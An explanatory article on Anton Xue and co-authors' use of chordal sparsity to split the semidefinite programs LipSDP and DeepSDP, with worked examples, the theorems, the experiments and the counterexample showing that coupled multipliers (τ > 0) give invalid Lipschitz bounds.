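# Anton Xue's work on chordal sparsity for Lipschitz estimation and neural network verification

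## How a semidefinite program bounds a network's sensitivity

Chordal sparsity is a pattern of zeros in a matrix that lets a solver replace one large matrix constraint with several smaller ones without changing the answer. In 2022 Anton Xue, then at the University of Pennsylvania, and several co-authors used it to speed up two methods for proving properties of neural networks. Each method produces a certificate, a computed proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Both methods use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix, and become slow as networks grow.

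*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue et al., 2022) presents a way to compute an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change when its input changes. Xue wrote it with Lars Lindemann, Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and Rajeev Alur, and it appeared at that year's IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) extends the idea to checking whether a network meets a safety specification. Bounding the rate of change is the simpler problem, and it already involves most of the techniques used for verification.

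### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. For a smooth function of one variable it is simply the steepest slope. A small constant means that no small disturbance of the input, however cleverly chosen, can move the output far.

The networks in question are feedforward networks. An input x₀ passes through h hidden layers, each of which multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function φ to every entry:

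xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, h − 1, and f(x₀) = Wₕxₕ + bₕ.

Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. Common choices of φ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the S-shaped function tanh.

Computing L exactly is intractable in general. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved the problem NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Their proof encodes a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, in the weights of such a network. With two hidden layers, even approximating L within a constant factor is NP-hard. Limiting the network to a few inputs does not remove the difficulty. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, and the obvious exact method goes through these regions one at a time. The exponent in its running time grows with both the input dimension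 and the depth. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that this enumeration is essentially optimal, under a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are.

So practical methods look for an upper bound instead. An upper bound that is too large is still safe to rely on, since it only overstates the network's sensitivity. The cheapest one comes from the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in a few lines. A weight matrix has as its constant its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. ReLU and tanh have constant 1. The bound is therefore

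L ≤ ‖Wₕ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the "trivial bound". Xue and colleagues computed it in under a tenth of a second for every network they tried, up to 50 layers deep.

The product is exact only if the direction each matrix stretches most, after passing through the activations, is also the direction the next matrix stretches most, which rarely happens. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case where every weight matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random and independent. In wide layers, each layer of activations then lowers the achievable stretch by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, and π⁴ is close to 100, so the product would overstate L by a factor of at least about 100. Trained networks are not random in this way, so this figure illustrates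 how fast the error can compound with depth rather than estimating the error for any real network.

### From one neuron to a matrix inequality

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed a tighter bound called LipSDP. Three of them (Robey, Hassani and Pappas) later worked with Xue on the decomposed version. Instead of the activation function's exact shape, LipSDP uses only an inequality that the function always satisfies.

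Take a single neuron first. An activation function φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if the straight line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. For ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. (The same interval is valid for the sigmoid function, though its slope never in fact exceeds ¼, so a tighter choice exists.) Let the neuron's input change by Δu and its output by Δφ as a result. The restriction then amounts to

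(Δφ − αΔu)(Δφ − βΔu) ≤ 0,

which for α = 0 and β = 1 becomes

Δφ(Δu − Δφ) ≥ 0.

The inequality means that when the input changes, the output moves in the same direction or not at all, and never moves further than the input. It is an example of a quadratic constraint, an inequality that is quadratic in the changes at a function's input and output and holds for every pair of points. LipSDP uses no other information about φ, so it gives the same bound for a ReLU network and a tanh network with the same weights.

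Each hidden neuron i contributes one such constraint. LipSDP multiplies it by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and adds up the results. The sum is still nonnegative, whatever the weights. Placing the weights on the diagonal of a matrix T gives the compact form

2ΔφᵀT(Δu − Δφ) ≥ 0,

where Δu and Δφ now stand for the lists of changes at all the neurons. T is the multiplier matrix. The 2019 paper also allowed entries off the diagonal that couple pairs of neurons, a step that turned out to be invalid, and everything here uses a diagonal T.

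Now take a network with one hidden layer and suppose the input changes by Δx. The biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another, so the changes obey Δu = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δφ. The goal is to show that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, since √ρ is then an upper bound on L. LipSDP looks for weights that make the following expression zero or negative for every choice of the vectors Δx and Δφ:

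‖W₁Δφ‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2ΔφᵀT(W₀Δx − Δφ) ≤ 0.

If it succeeds, the bound follows. For changes that occur in the network, the last term is a sum of true constraints, so it is at least zero. The first two terms together must then be at most zero, which means ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². This argument does not depend on a particular input, training data or a region of the input space, so the bound holds for every pair of inputs.

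The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the combined vector (Δx, Δφ). Its matrix, with a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, is

M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ ].

A quadratic form is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue, a condition written M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0. Because the unknowns ρ and λᵢ enter M only linearly, the condition is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. LipSDP is the optimisation problem

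minimise ρ subject to M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0, with T diagonal and nonnegative.

This is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum. The square root of that minimum is the bound on L.

Deeper networks work the same way. The vector of changes now runs through all the layers, (Δx₀, Δx₁, …, Δxₕ), and the expression becomes

‖WₕΔxₕ‖² − ρ‖Δx₀‖² + 2 Σₖ Δxₖ₊₁ᵀTₖ₊₁(WₖΔxₖ − Δxₖ₊₁) ≤ 0,

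where k runs from 0 to h − 1 and Tₖ₊₁ is the part of T that belongs to layer k + 1. The method has to treat the change at each neuron as a free quantity, tied to the others only through the quadratic constraints, and so every neuron adds a row and a column to the matrix. Its size is the number of inputs plus the total number of hidden neurons.

That size makes LipSDP slow to solve. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, put the practical limit of most general-purpose solvers on a regular computer at matrices with a few hundred rows. Fazlyab and colleagues solved larger problems, but the running time grew quickly. With the diagonal T, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons took about 5 seconds and one with 3,000 neurons took about 735 seconds, so six times the neurons took about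 140 times as long. For very deep networks, they cut the network into short stretches, bounded each one and multiplied the bounds. This handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but it brings back the looseness of the product rule at every cut.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what the program gains. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, describe one with a single input, a single output and two tanh neurons. W₀ is the column (−1, −1), the hidden biases are −1 and 1, and W₁ is the row (−1, 1). The output bias of −0.5 has no effect on slopes. Written out, the network is

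f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

a bump that follows the cosine function closely between −π/2 and π/2.

The norm product is easy. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the bound is √2 · √2 = 2.

For LipSDP, take T = tI, which gives both neurons the same weight t. Call the input change a and the changes at the two neurons p and q. Then W₀Δx = (−a, −a) and W₁Δφ = q − p, and the expression that must never be positive is

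(q − p)² − ρa² − 2ta(p + q) − 2t(p² + q²).

Write s = p + q and d = q − p, so that p² + q² = (s² + d²)/2. Substituting and completing the square gives

(1 − t)d² − t(s + a)² + (t − ρ)a².

The three quantities d, s + a and a can take any values independently, so the expression is at most zero exactly when no square has a positive coefficient. This requires t ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1, reached at t = 1, and since ρ stands for L², LipSDP certifies L ≤ 1. Unequal weights would not lower ρ, because swapping the two neurons leaves the problem unchanged, and by convexity the average of a solution and its swapped copy is also a solution, with equal weights and the same ρ.

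The true constant is slightly lower. The slope of f is

f′(x) = sech²(x + 1) − sech²(x − 1),

where sech² is the derivative of tanh, and its largest absolute value is about 0.93, near x = −1.06 and x = 1.06. So the norm product is more than twice the true value and LipSDP is about 7 per cent above it.

The norm product is too large here because the first matrix sends every input change into the direction (1, 1), moving both neurons equally, while the second responds only to the difference between the neurons. Without activation functions, the two matrices would cancel, since W₁W₀ = 0. The output varies only because the neurons can have different slopes at the same input.

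The remaining gap, between 1 and 0.93, arises because LipSDP ignores the biases, which cancelled at the start. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the slopes of the two neurons, the slope of the network is σ₁ − σ₂, and this reaches 1 when one neuron is at its steepest and the other is completely flat. That never quite happens in this network. When the first neuron is at its steepest, at x = −1, the biases leave the second with a slope of about 0.07. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) call the value obtained by letting all the slopes vary independently the "formal global Lipschitz constant", and they point out that most work on global bounds estimates this quantity and not the true constant. In the example the formal constant is 1, and LipSDP finds it exactly. No method that ignores the biases could give a tighter valid bound, since changing them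 to −5 and 5 would bring the true constant very close to 1.

LipSDP's bound can exceed the formal constant, but Wang and colleagues proved that for networks with one hidden layer it does so by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. For deeper networks, the hardness result for two hidden layers implies that no polynomial-time method, including LipSDP, can guarantee a bound within a constant factor of the true constant unless P = NP. The evidence for LipSDP on deeper networks is therefore empirical. Fazlyab and colleagues tested it on networks with five hidden layers that classify handwritten digits, and found that the version with diagonal T gave smaller upper bounds than the two competing methods they tested.

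### Chordal graphs and the decomposition theorem

In a deep network, most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero because each term of the sum above involves only two neighbouring layers. For example, the sum contains no product of a neuron in the second layer and one in the ninth. Chordal decomposition exploits these zeros, and it starts by representing their pattern as a graph.

The sparsity pattern of a symmetric matrix is a graph with one vertex for each row and an edge between vertices i and j if the entry in row i and column j is allowed to be nonzero. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge, so it corresponds to a block of the matrix whose entries are all allowed to be nonzero. A clique is maximal if no other vertex can be added to it. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, which is an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours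 on the cycle. A chain of vertices is chordal because it has no cycles. A square has no chord, but adding one diagonal makes it chordal, with two triangles as its maximal cliques.

The theorem states that a matrix with a chordal sparsity pattern is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalue) exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite blocks, one for each maximal clique. Each block is placed in the rows and columns of its clique, with zeros everywhere else. An LMI of the form M ⪯ 0 fits after a change of sign. Zheng and colleagues trace the result to Griewank and Toint in 1984 and to Agler and co-authors in 1988.

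The matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2) has the chain 1–2–3 as its graph, with maximal cliques {1, 2} and {2, 3}. One valid split uses the block with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) for the first clique and the block with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) for the second. Both blocks have positive diagonal entries and determinant 1, so both are positive definite. They overlap only in the middle entry of the full matrix, where 1 + 1 gives the required 2.

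The only difficulty is how to divide that shared entry between the two blocks. If the first block takes c and the second takes the rest, the first is positive semidefinite when c ≥ ½, and the second when at least ½ remains. With a middle entry of 2, any c between ½ and 1½ works. With a middle entry of 1, only c = ½ works, and below 1 no split exists. The determinant of the full matrix also turns negative below 1, as the theorem requires. Checking the two overlapping submatrices separately would not be enough. With a middle entry of 0.6, both would pass because each would include the entire 0.6, even though the full matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

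One direction of the theorem is immediate, since a sum of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. The other direction uses Gaussian elimination. Every chordal graph has a vertex whose neighbours all share edges with one another. Clearing that vertex's row and column subtracts a positive semidefinite piece that lies inside one clique, so no nonzero entries appear outside the pattern, and elimination can continue with the next vertex. In the example, clearing the first row subtracts the block with rows (2, 1) and (1, ½) and leaves the block with rows (1½, 1) and (1, 2), which is the split with c = ½.

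The theorem fails without chordality. One counterexample uses a square with no diagonal, whose maximal cliques are its four sides. Suppose the matrix has 1.5 in every diagonal entry, 1 in the entries for three sides and −1 in those for the fourth. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 ± √2, all positive, but it can't be split into positive semidefinite 2 × 2 blocks, one for each side. Each block would have 1 or −1 off its diagonal, so its diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 2. The four blocks would need a total of at least 8, but the matrix's diagonal entries add up to only 6. The usual remedy is to treat some zeros as if they could be nonzero, which adds edges until the graph is chordal but makes the cliques larger.

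In a semidefinite program, the matrix entries depend on unknowns, and the solver finds their values and the division of the shared entries at the same time. The decomposed program has the same optimum as the original because the theorem holds in both directions. It can be faster to solve because the time a semidefinite constraint takes grows steeply with its size. Xue and colleagues give the cube of the number of rows as a generous lower bound on that time, and at that rate ten blocks of a tenth the size take a hundredth as long as one large block. Real blocks overlap, and the solver must also enforce the equations that make them add up to the original matrix, so the actual speedup depends on the size and number of cliques that the network's layers produce.

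## Splitting the Lipschitz program into small blocks

When T is diagonal, the nonzero entries of LipSDP's matrix lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Each block covers two neighbouring layers and shares one of them with the next block. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* calls this pattern block-tridiagonal. Xue and colleagues use these blocks as the cliques of a chordal decomposition and call the resulting program Chordal-LipSDP.

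In the corresponding graph, each neuron is connected to all other neurons in its own layer and the adjacent layers, with the inputs counted as a layer. This graph is chordal. If a cycle has four or more vertices, any vertex in the earliest layer it reaches has two neighbours on the cycle, each in that same layer or the next. These neighbours therefore share an edge, which is a chord of the cycle.

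For ReLU and tanh, some of these edges stand for entries that are zero. Both functions have a lower slope limit of 0, so the matrix contains no product of two different neurons in the same layer, except in the last hidden layer. But without the edges inside layers, two neurons in one layer and two in the next would form a square with no diagonal, and the decomposition theorem would not apply. Keeping the edges makes the graph chordal and does not change the answer.

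### The three theorems

Xue and colleagues prove their results for a larger family of programs, in which T may also couple pairs of neurons. They number the hidden neurons consecutively, layer after layer, and choose a whole number τ, the coupling width. The multiplier matrix is then

T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with all λ ≥ 0,

where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the second sum runs over pairs i < j with j − i ≤ τ. At τ = 0 the second sum is empty and T is diagonal. At the other extreme, T couples every pair of hidden neurons, as in the most elaborate version of LipSDP from 2019.

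Let n₁ be the number of inputs and n₂, …, n_K the widths of the hidden layers. The depth K includes the output layer, so there are K − 1 hidden layers. Let S(k) = n₁ + … + n_k, with S(0) = 0. The matrix then has N = S(K) rows.

Theorem 1 locates the nonzero entries. The entry in row i and column j can be nonzero only if, for some k, both i and j lie between S(k − 1) + 1 and S(k + 1) + τ. Theorem 2 establishes that the graph with these edges is chordal and that its maximal cliques are these same ranges, up to the first one that reaches row N. Each clique has

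n_k + n_(k+1) + τ

members, except the last, which stops at N. The extra τ comes from couplings that straddle the boundary between two layers. Suppose T couples the last neuron of one layer to the first neuron of the next. The expression then contains the output change of the later neuron multiplied by the input change of the earlier one. That input change depends on the whole layer before it, so the product links neurons two layers apart.

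One of the paper's illustrations uses an input and four hidden layers, each of size 3, which gives a matrix with 15 rows. At τ = 0 there are four cliques of size 6. At τ = 4 there are three, of sizes 10, 10 and 9. At τ = 11 all the hidden neurons are coupled and a single clique covers the whole matrix, so it can't be split into smaller blocks.

Theorem 3 concerns the decomposed program, which is

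minimise ρ subject to M(ρ, T) = Σₖ EₖᵀMₖEₖ and Mₖ ⪯ 0 for every clique k.

Eₖ is a zero-one matrix that places the small block Mₖ in the rows and columns of its clique. The theorem is that this program and LipSDP have the same feasible pairs (ρ, T) and therefore the same optimum. It follows directly from applying the decomposition theorem to −M. In the published version, Xue and colleagues add that the comparison assumes the same T in both programs. "No loss of accuracy" therefore means no loss relative to LipSDP with the same τ.

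A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each is small enough to solve in its split form. Let its weights be the nonzero numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂. The matrix M has rows (−ρ, λ₁w₀, 0), (λ₁w₀, −2λ₁, λ₂w₁) and (0, λ₂w₁, w₂² − 2λ₂). Its two cliques share only the middle entry, −2λ₁. If the first block takes −c of it and the second takes the rest, neither block has a positive eigenvalue when their diagonal entries are negative and

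ρc ≥ λ₁²w₀² and (2λ₁ − c)(2λ₂ − w₂²) ≥ λ₂²w₁².

Setting λ₂ = w₂² minimizes the second block's share of the middle entry, which is then w₁²w₂². Setting λ₁ and c to w₁²w₂² as well minimizes ρ in the first block, giving ρ = w₀²w₁²w₂² and the bound L ≤ |w₀w₁w₂|. This is the norm product, as expected, because with one neuron per layer there are no directions that could fail to line up. The second block's share of the entry connecting the two blocks, w₁²w₂², is the squared Lipschitz bound for everything after the first neuron, and the first block depends on that part of the network only through this value.

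### What the split saves

The largest network in the experiments has depth 50, with two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. LipSDP's single constraint has 2 + 49 × 50 = 2,452 rows. At τ = 0, Chordal-LipSDP replaces it with 49 constraints, one with 52 rows and the others with 100. If the computation for each constraint grows with the cube of its size, the total falls from about 14.7 billion units to 48 million, a factor of about 300.

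The saving grows with depth, because the size of a block depends only on the widths of two neighbouring layers. For networks of the same width, the cubic count falls by a factor of about 48 at depth 20, 11 at depth 10 and less than 3 at depth 5. A network with a single hidden layer has only one clique, so the method can't speed up the computation, however wide the network is.

The solver must also make the blocks add up to M, so these factors do not measure runtime. For the largest network, LipSDP has 2,451 unknowns, namely ρ and one weight per hidden neuron. Splitting M into blocks adds 243,778 unknown entries and 182,578 linear equations, counting each symmetric pair of entries once. About two thirds of the equations just copy an entry of M into the only block that contains it. The other 61,200 concern the shared layers, where the solver must find how to divide each entry among the blocks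 that share it.

Some solvers now do the decomposition internally. *Chordal decomposition*, a tutorial for the widely used Julia optimisation package JuMP, lists Clarabel and COSMO among them. A user who writes down LipSDP at τ = 0 may therefore get much of the benefit without deriving the cliques by hand.

### The experiments

Xue and colleagues generated 50 networks with random weights, one for each combination of five widths from 10 to 50 and ten depths from 5 to 50. All had two inputs and two outputs. They ran LipSDP and Chordal-LipSDP on each network with τ from 0 to 6. They used the solver MOSEK 9.3 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on a 28-core Intel i9-9940X machine with 125 GB of memory.

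They also compared both programs with the norm product and with CP-Lip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet that captures dependencies between layers. CP-Lip works for general activation functions, but its running time grows exponentially with depth, so they ran it only up to depth 25. It was fast on shallow networks but quickly fell behind on deeper ones.

Chordal-LipSDP scaled much better than LipSDP as depth increased, especially above depth 20. At depth 10 or less it was not necessarily faster, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the overhead of creating many small constraints and the equation that links them. The cubic count fits this explanation, since overhead can offset much of a theoretical saving of 3 or 11 times. The split program also needed more resources, and on the largest network the machine sometimes terminated the run when τ was 8 or more.

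The speedup at τ = 0 matters most, because only that setting's bounds turned out to be valid in general. Xue and colleagues plot the runtimes as curves and state no speedup factor for this case. Both methods were fastest at τ = 0, and the authors mention better scaling at higher τ as a further advantage of Chordal-LipSDP, so the relative gain at τ = 0 may be smaller than the plots suggest overall. The gain is unlikely to disappear on deep networks, though, because τ hardly affects block size. In the largest network, most blocks have 100 rows at τ = 0 and 106 at τ = 6. The comparison also depends on which form of the problem is solved, since using the dual form often made LipSDP ten times faster but did not noticeably help Chordal-LipSDP.

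The experiments test speed on 50 random networks. None was trained, so the results do not show how tight the bound is on a network that someone would want to certify. Xue and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution written N(0, 1/2). Whether 1/2 is the variance or the standard deviation, a 50 × 50 matrix of such weights typically stretches some vector by a factor of 7 or more, which puts the norm product for the largest network above 10⁴⁰. Such large numbers may be why they found it helpful to rescale the weights before solving the larger problems.

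In the second set of results, on accuracy, the computed value fell rapidly as τ increased, by at least an order of magnitude, and was lower than both the norm product and CP-Lip. Xue and colleagues presented τ as a setting that users can raise to get a tighter bound in a modest amount of extra time. This would be a considerable advantage if the lower values were still upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

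### Coupled neurons and a false bound

Pauli and colleagues introduced the network with two tanh neurons from the previous section as a counterexample to the coupled version of LipSDP. Its weights are the column W₀ = (−1, −1) and the row W₁ = (−1, 1). With a diagonal T, LipSDP certifies L ≤ 1, and the true constant is about 0.93.

Now set τ = 1, which allows the two neurons to be coupled, and choose

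T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ,

the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two entries of W₀ are equal, so TW₀ = 0. Multiplying out W₁ᵀW₁ gives T again. The LipSDP matrix becomes

M(ρ, T) = [ −ρ, 0 ; 0, −2T + T ] = [ −ρ, 0 ; 0, −T ].

Since T has eigenvalues 0 and 2, M has no positive eigenvalue for any ρ ≥ 0. The program therefore wrongly certifies every L > 0 as a Lipschitz bound. This would mean that the network's output never changes, but it rises by about 0.56 when the input moves from −1 to 0.

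The solver has made no numerical error here. The fault lies in the constraint that coupling adds. For a pair of neurons i and j, the program assumes that

(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ) − (Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)) ≥ 0.

In the example, both neurons receive the same input change, so Δu₁ − Δu₂ = 0 and the condition reduces to −(Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if both outputs change by the same amount, but the biases place the neurons at different points on the tanh curve. When the network's input moves from −1 to 0, the first neuron goes from tanh(0) to tanh(−1), a change of −0.76, while the second goes from tanh(2) to tanh(1), a change of −0.20. The left side is then about −0.31, which violates the condition.

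The proof in the 2019 paper fails when it extends a result about neuron values to changes in those values. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove a correct lemma about values. If two neurons use the same activation function φ, then (uᵢ, φ(uᵢ)) and (uⱼ, φ(uⱼ)) are two points on one graph, so the slope restriction applies to the line between them. To extend the lemma to changes, they fix a starting point u for each neuron and consider the shifted function δ ↦ φ(u + δ) − φ(u). Each shifted function satisfies the slope restriction, but neurons with different starting points have different shifted functions. The lemma does not apply to their changes because these are not points on one graph.

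A diagonal T avoids the problem because each of its constraints compares a neuron only with itself. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) uses this slope restriction on the scalar function to derive the standard constraints on changes.

Pauli and colleagues also give a counterexample to the lemma itself, using ReLU with the same T. The inputs to the two neurons change from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1). The input change is then (1.5, 1) and the output change is (0, 1), so the quadratic form 2ΔφᵀT(Δu − Δφ) equals 2 × (−1) × 1.5 = −3. They print the value as −2, which would be correct if −1.5 were −1, but the lemma fails either way because both values are negative.

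In the 2019 paper, Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the fully coupled program gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound, the norm of the product WₕWₕ₋₁ … W₀. This is the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its activation functions. Closeness to a lower bound normally suggests that an upper bound is very accurate, but the counterexample shows that the coupled program's value may not be an upper bound at all. For the two-neuron network, the program returns exactly W₁W₀ = 0, although the true Lipschitz constant is greater than 0.

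For the same reason, the order-of-magnitude drop in the 2022 experiments is not evidence of greater accuracy. Raising τ gives the solver more choices of T, some of which rest on false constraints, and the solver will use any that lowers ρ. A value computed with τ > 0 may still be above the true constant for a particular network, but the program does not guarantee this.

### The correction

Pauli and colleagues published their counterexample in 2020, two years before the work on Chordal-LipSDP. Xue and colleagues still presented τ as a way to tighten the bound in the first version of their paper, from April 2022, and in the version published at the conference later that year. In a January 2024 revision, they added a footnote saying they had learned of the counterexample after publication. They concede that in general "only the (τ = 0) case will certify the Lipschitz constant", and add that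 their techniques for analysing the sparsity remain valid. The revision's abstract and conclusion still recommend τ for tighter estimates, so a reader who skips the footnote could easily choose an unsafe setting. Xue, Lindemann and Alur later removed the corresponding parameter from the verification paper.

The footnote is right about the sparsity analysis. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 use only the positions of the nonzero entries in T and the weight matrices, so they hold whether or not T represents a true statement about the activation functions. Theorem 3 shows that LipSDP and Chordal-LipSDP have the same optimum for every τ. Whether that optimum is an upper bound on L depends entirely on the quadratic constraints, which are true at τ = 0 but can give a false bound in both programs at τ > 0.

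Later work keeps T diagonal. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) does so explicitly to avoid the counterexamples, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) states LipSDP with diagonal multipliers from the start. With τ fixed at 0, Chordal-LipSDP computes the diagonal LipSDP bound and no longer offers a choice between speed and accuracy. A tighter bound would require additional constraints that are valid for changes in the activations.

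## Splitting the program that verifies a safety specification

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change, but many safety questions are about which values the output can take. A safety specification is a condition that the output must meet for every input in a given set. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas try to prove such specifications with DeepSDP, a semidefinite program that uses quadratic constraints much as LipSDP does to bound a Lipschitz constant. Xue, Lindemann and Alur also split DeepSDP into smaller blocks. The main new difficulty is that some specifications contain products of inputs and outputs, which destroy the chordal pattern.

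### How DeepSDP proves a specification

Take as the specification a gain limit,

‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖ for every x in a set X.

If X contains 0, this can hold only when f(0) = 0. DeepSDP adds up three quadratic expressions to prove it.

The first describes X. If X is a box in which an input coordinate v lies between a and b, then (v − a)(b − v) ≥ 0 everywhere in the box. DeepSDP gives each coordinate's product a nonnegative weight and adds up the weighted products.

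The second describes the activations. For a ReLU or tanh neuron with input u and output y, one valid constraint is

y(u − y) ≥ 0,

because y always lies between 0 and u. LipSDP's constraint has the same form, but it concerns the change between two runs of the network, whereas this one concerns the values in a single run. The biases therefore no longer cancel. To include them, DeepSDP appends a constant 1 to the vector of unknowns, which becomes z = (x, x₁, …, xₕ, 1).

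The third expression is ‖f(x)‖² − κ²‖x‖², which is positive exactly when the gain limit fails. Let γ be the list of all the weights and Z(γ) the matrix of the whole sum, so that

zᵀZ(γ)z = [input set] + [activations] + ‖f(x)‖² − κ²‖x‖².

DeepSDP searches for a γ that gives Z(γ) ⪯ 0. If it finds one, the specification holds by the same argument as for LipSDP, because the first two parts are never negative for a real run that starts in X. κ² enters the matrix linearly, so the solver can also minimise it to find the smallest gain it can certify.

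If no such γ exists, the network may still meet the specification, because the constraints also admit combinations of values that the network never produces, and one of these may violate the specification. The two-neuron tanh network from the earlier sections is an example when its biases are zero. Both neurons then compute tanh(−x), and the output layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is 0 for every input. Yet with the constraints above, DeepSDP cannot certify any κ below 1 on a set containing x = −1. At that input, both neurons receive 1, and the constraints allow one to output 1 and the other 0, which would make the network's output −1.

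### When the specification links input and output

Z(γ) has a row for each input, one for each hidden neuron and one for the constant. With a diagonal T, the activation constraints produce the same overlapping blocks as in LipSDP. The row for the constant can be full, since the biases multiply neuron values. The graph stays chordal, because a vertex joined to all the others supplies a chord for every cycle of four or more vertices that passes through it. Each clique gains this vertex.

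The gain limit adds only products within the input layer and within the last hidden layer, and the pattern already allows both. Some other specifications also add products between these two layers. Suppose the network predicts the next state of a machine, and the specification is that the state moves by at most r in one step, or ‖f(x) − x‖² ≤ r². Expanding the square gives the term −2xᵀf(x), which multiplies the inputs by the neurons of the last hidden layer.

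Let V₁ be the set of inputs and V₂, …, V_K the hidden layers. The new term connects V_K to V₁, so one neuron from each layer makes a cycle. If K is at least 4, this cycle has no chord, so the decomposition theorem no longer applies.

The remedy is to add edges until the graph is chordal again, which is called a chordal extension. Xue, Lindemann and Alur connect every neuron in V_K to every other vertex. Without V_K and the constant, the remaining layers form an open chain, which is chordal for the same reason as in LipSDP. Putting back vertices that connect to everything cannot create a cycle without a chord. The resulting graph has K − 2 maximal cliques, and the kth is

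V_k ∪ V_(k+1) ∪ V_K ∪ {constant}, for k = 1, …, K − 2.

Chordal-DeepSDP splits Z(γ) ⪯ 0 over these cliques and, by the decomposition theorem, accepts exactly the same γ as DeepSDP.

The main test case is a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Xue, Lindemann and Alur trained networks to predict the next state, and one of them, Cart40, has hidden layers of 40 neurons. Feeding its prediction back in as the next input gives a longer network that predicts several steps ahead. The output matrix of each copy merges with the first weight matrix of the next, so three steps make a network with 12 hidden layers.

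DeepSDP's matrix for this network has 4 + 12 × 40 + 1 = 485 rows (the paper's figure of 484 leaves out the constant). Chordal-DeepSDP replaces it with 11 blocks, one with 85 rows and ten with 121. The sum of the cubed row counts falls from about 114 million to 18 million, a factor of 6.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) had already used chordal sparsity in DeepSDP in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*. They found overlapping blocks with a full last row and column, a shape known as a block-arrow, and reported a significant speedup with no loss of accuracy. Xue, Lindemann and Alur describe that work as limited to constraints on the output, while theirs accepts any quadratic specification that links input and output. They also write that the earlier paper only conjectures chordality, but Newton and Papachristodoulou say they show it, so the wider class of specifications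 is the safer claim to novelty.

A gain limit does not need that wider class. It contains no product of an input and an output, so its graph is an open chain plus the constant and needs no extra edges. For the three-step Cart40, the plain block-arrow split gives one block with 45 rows and eleven with 81, and its cubic count is about a third of Chordal-DeepSDP's.

### The second split

The added edges put V_K into every block, although Z(γ) has no entries that link V_K to most of the other layers. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 takes advantage of this by dividing each block from the second to the second-last into two:

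V_k ∪ V_(k+1) ∪ {constant} and V_K ∪ {constant}, for k = 2, …, K − 3.

The first block must stay whole because it contains the link between V₁ and V_K. The last block must also stay whole, as it does in the 2022 version of the paper, because no other block contains the link between the last two hidden layers, V_(K−1) and V_K. If it were divided, the blocks could not add up to Z(γ) unless the entries corresponding to the weights between those layers were zero.

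For the three-step Cart40, nine of the ten blocks with 121 rows become pairs with 81 and 41 rows. The cubic count drops below 8 million, about a fifteenth of DeepSDP's. (The nine blocks with 41 rows all occupy the same rows and columns, so one of them would be enough.)

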